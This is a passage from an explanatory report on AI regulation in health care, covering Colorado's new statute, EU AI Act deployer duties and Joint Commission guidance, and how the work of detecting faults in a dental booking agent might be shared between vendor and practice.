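Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, draft or route information for human review in administrative work. An agent that drafts bookings for a receptionist to approve might qualify, while one that turns patients away by itself would be less likely to. The exemption makes most sense if the receptionist reads the drafts, and Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts showed that having a reviewer is poor evidence that anyone checked the work.

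The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) advises health care organisations to review their AI tools before then.

Draft rules published in October 2026 kept the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the final rules will arrive too late for companies to prepare. Crenshaw asks for at least 12 months after publication and an estimate of the costs. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that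 this promise does not bind future decisions.

The Joint Commission's guidance recommends more than these laws require, but it is voluntary (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). Under the guidance, health organisations should question vendors and name the people who will monitor each tool, though they may pay an outside company to do the monitoring. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* describes a related scheme that recognises hospitals and health systems with suitable governance, monitoring and training. Such a certificate is evidence that a hospital has a process for finding faults, but it does not show what share of faults the process finds.

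### Which duties need detection skill?

A practice can carry out some of these duties well without understanding machine learning, but others depend on someone first recognising a fault.

| Duty or recommendation | What the practice would do | Does it depend on spotting a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (EU, high-risk) | Save the records it controls | No |
| Support AI literacy (EU, all systems) | Train its staff | No |
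| Identify decision support tools (US health rule) | List the tools it uses | No, although finding discrimination does |
| Suspend the system and report risks (EU, high-risk) | Switch it off and contact the vendor and authorities | Yes, before the duty begins |
| Assign competent oversight and monitor (EU, high-risk) | Choose a suitable person and give them time | Yes |
| Review decisions on request (Colorado) | Reconsider one person's case | Yes, but the complaint identifies the case |
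| Test on local data (Joint Commission and CHAI, voluntary) | Compare the agent's results with known right answers | Yes |

Anyone can switch off a risky system, but the duty to suspend it starts only when the practice has reason to suspect a risk. If the manager catches 40% of dangerous bookings, she can report at most 40% of them. She also needs another way to take bookings, because staff who have forgotten how to manage without the agent will hesitate to switch it off.

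Colorado's right to review requires less of the practice because the patient has already chosen the case and given a reason to doubt it. The reviewer only has to judge the case. But this helps only patients who know that something went wrong. Someone whose infection the agent treated as routine may gratefully accept Thursday's appointment and never ask for a review.

Operators don't need to be able to detect faults to limit an agent's permissions, and doing so can limit the harm even from faults nobody has found. An agent without permission to cancel appointments, for example, cannot cancel one for the wrong patient. Article 26 does not mention permissions. A practice would have to limit them if the vendor's instructions said so, but otherwise it could comply with the article while giving the agent more access than it needs.

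### Who should carry the burden?

The first argument for placing most of the burden on developers is that it avoids duplicated work. A manager needs about 30 hours of untargeted testing to be fairly sure of seeing a 1-in-200 fault. If 500 practices use the same agent and each tests every monthly update, they spend 15,000 hours a month looking for the same fault. The vendor could test each update once, in 30 hours, with better tools and a safe copy of the booking system. It can also fix the fault for everyone, which no practice can do.

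In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is overseeing the system. If the overseer catches few errors, a law that relies on human oversight may mainly determine who is blamed for them.

The argument for outside auditors is that the vendor has an obvious reason to report good results. It took independent researchers to measure how many cases the Epic Sepsis Model missed. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, favours the legal scholar Ben Green's proposal that a government institution should have to justify and evaluate an algorithm before using it, and put it through democratic review. A dental practice has no public body to consult, but it could at least refuse to buy an agent that nobody outside the vendor had tested.

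There are also good reasons to leave part of the burden with the practice. Its staff know things an outside auditor will not, such as that the only dentist who does extractions is away on Fridays. The practice writes some of the agent's instructions and decides how much other work its reviewer has. It can also switch the agent off immediately, while a complaint to the vendor may take weeks. If the practice had no responsibility, it would have less reason to check the agent's bookings.

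These arguments mostly concern different faults, so they don't have to conflict. The vendor is better placed to find faults that affect every customer, and the practice those that come from its own rules, patients or working day. Harder cases need both, such as when a model that handles most emergencies correctly fails on a local expression. The practice can discover that fault only if it has the logs, and the vendor will hear about it only if the practice reports it. A law that requires the practice to monitor the model but gives it no right to see the logs therefore doesn't give it the means to find such faults.

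Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that under Colorado's law, developers and deployers can each be liable for unlawful discrimination according to their relative fault. The law also voids contract terms that would shield either of them from liability for its own violations. Neither a vendor nor a clinic can therefore use a contract to shift its share of the liability to the other, which gives the clinic a practical reason to keep dated notes of what it tested, what it found and when it told the vendor.
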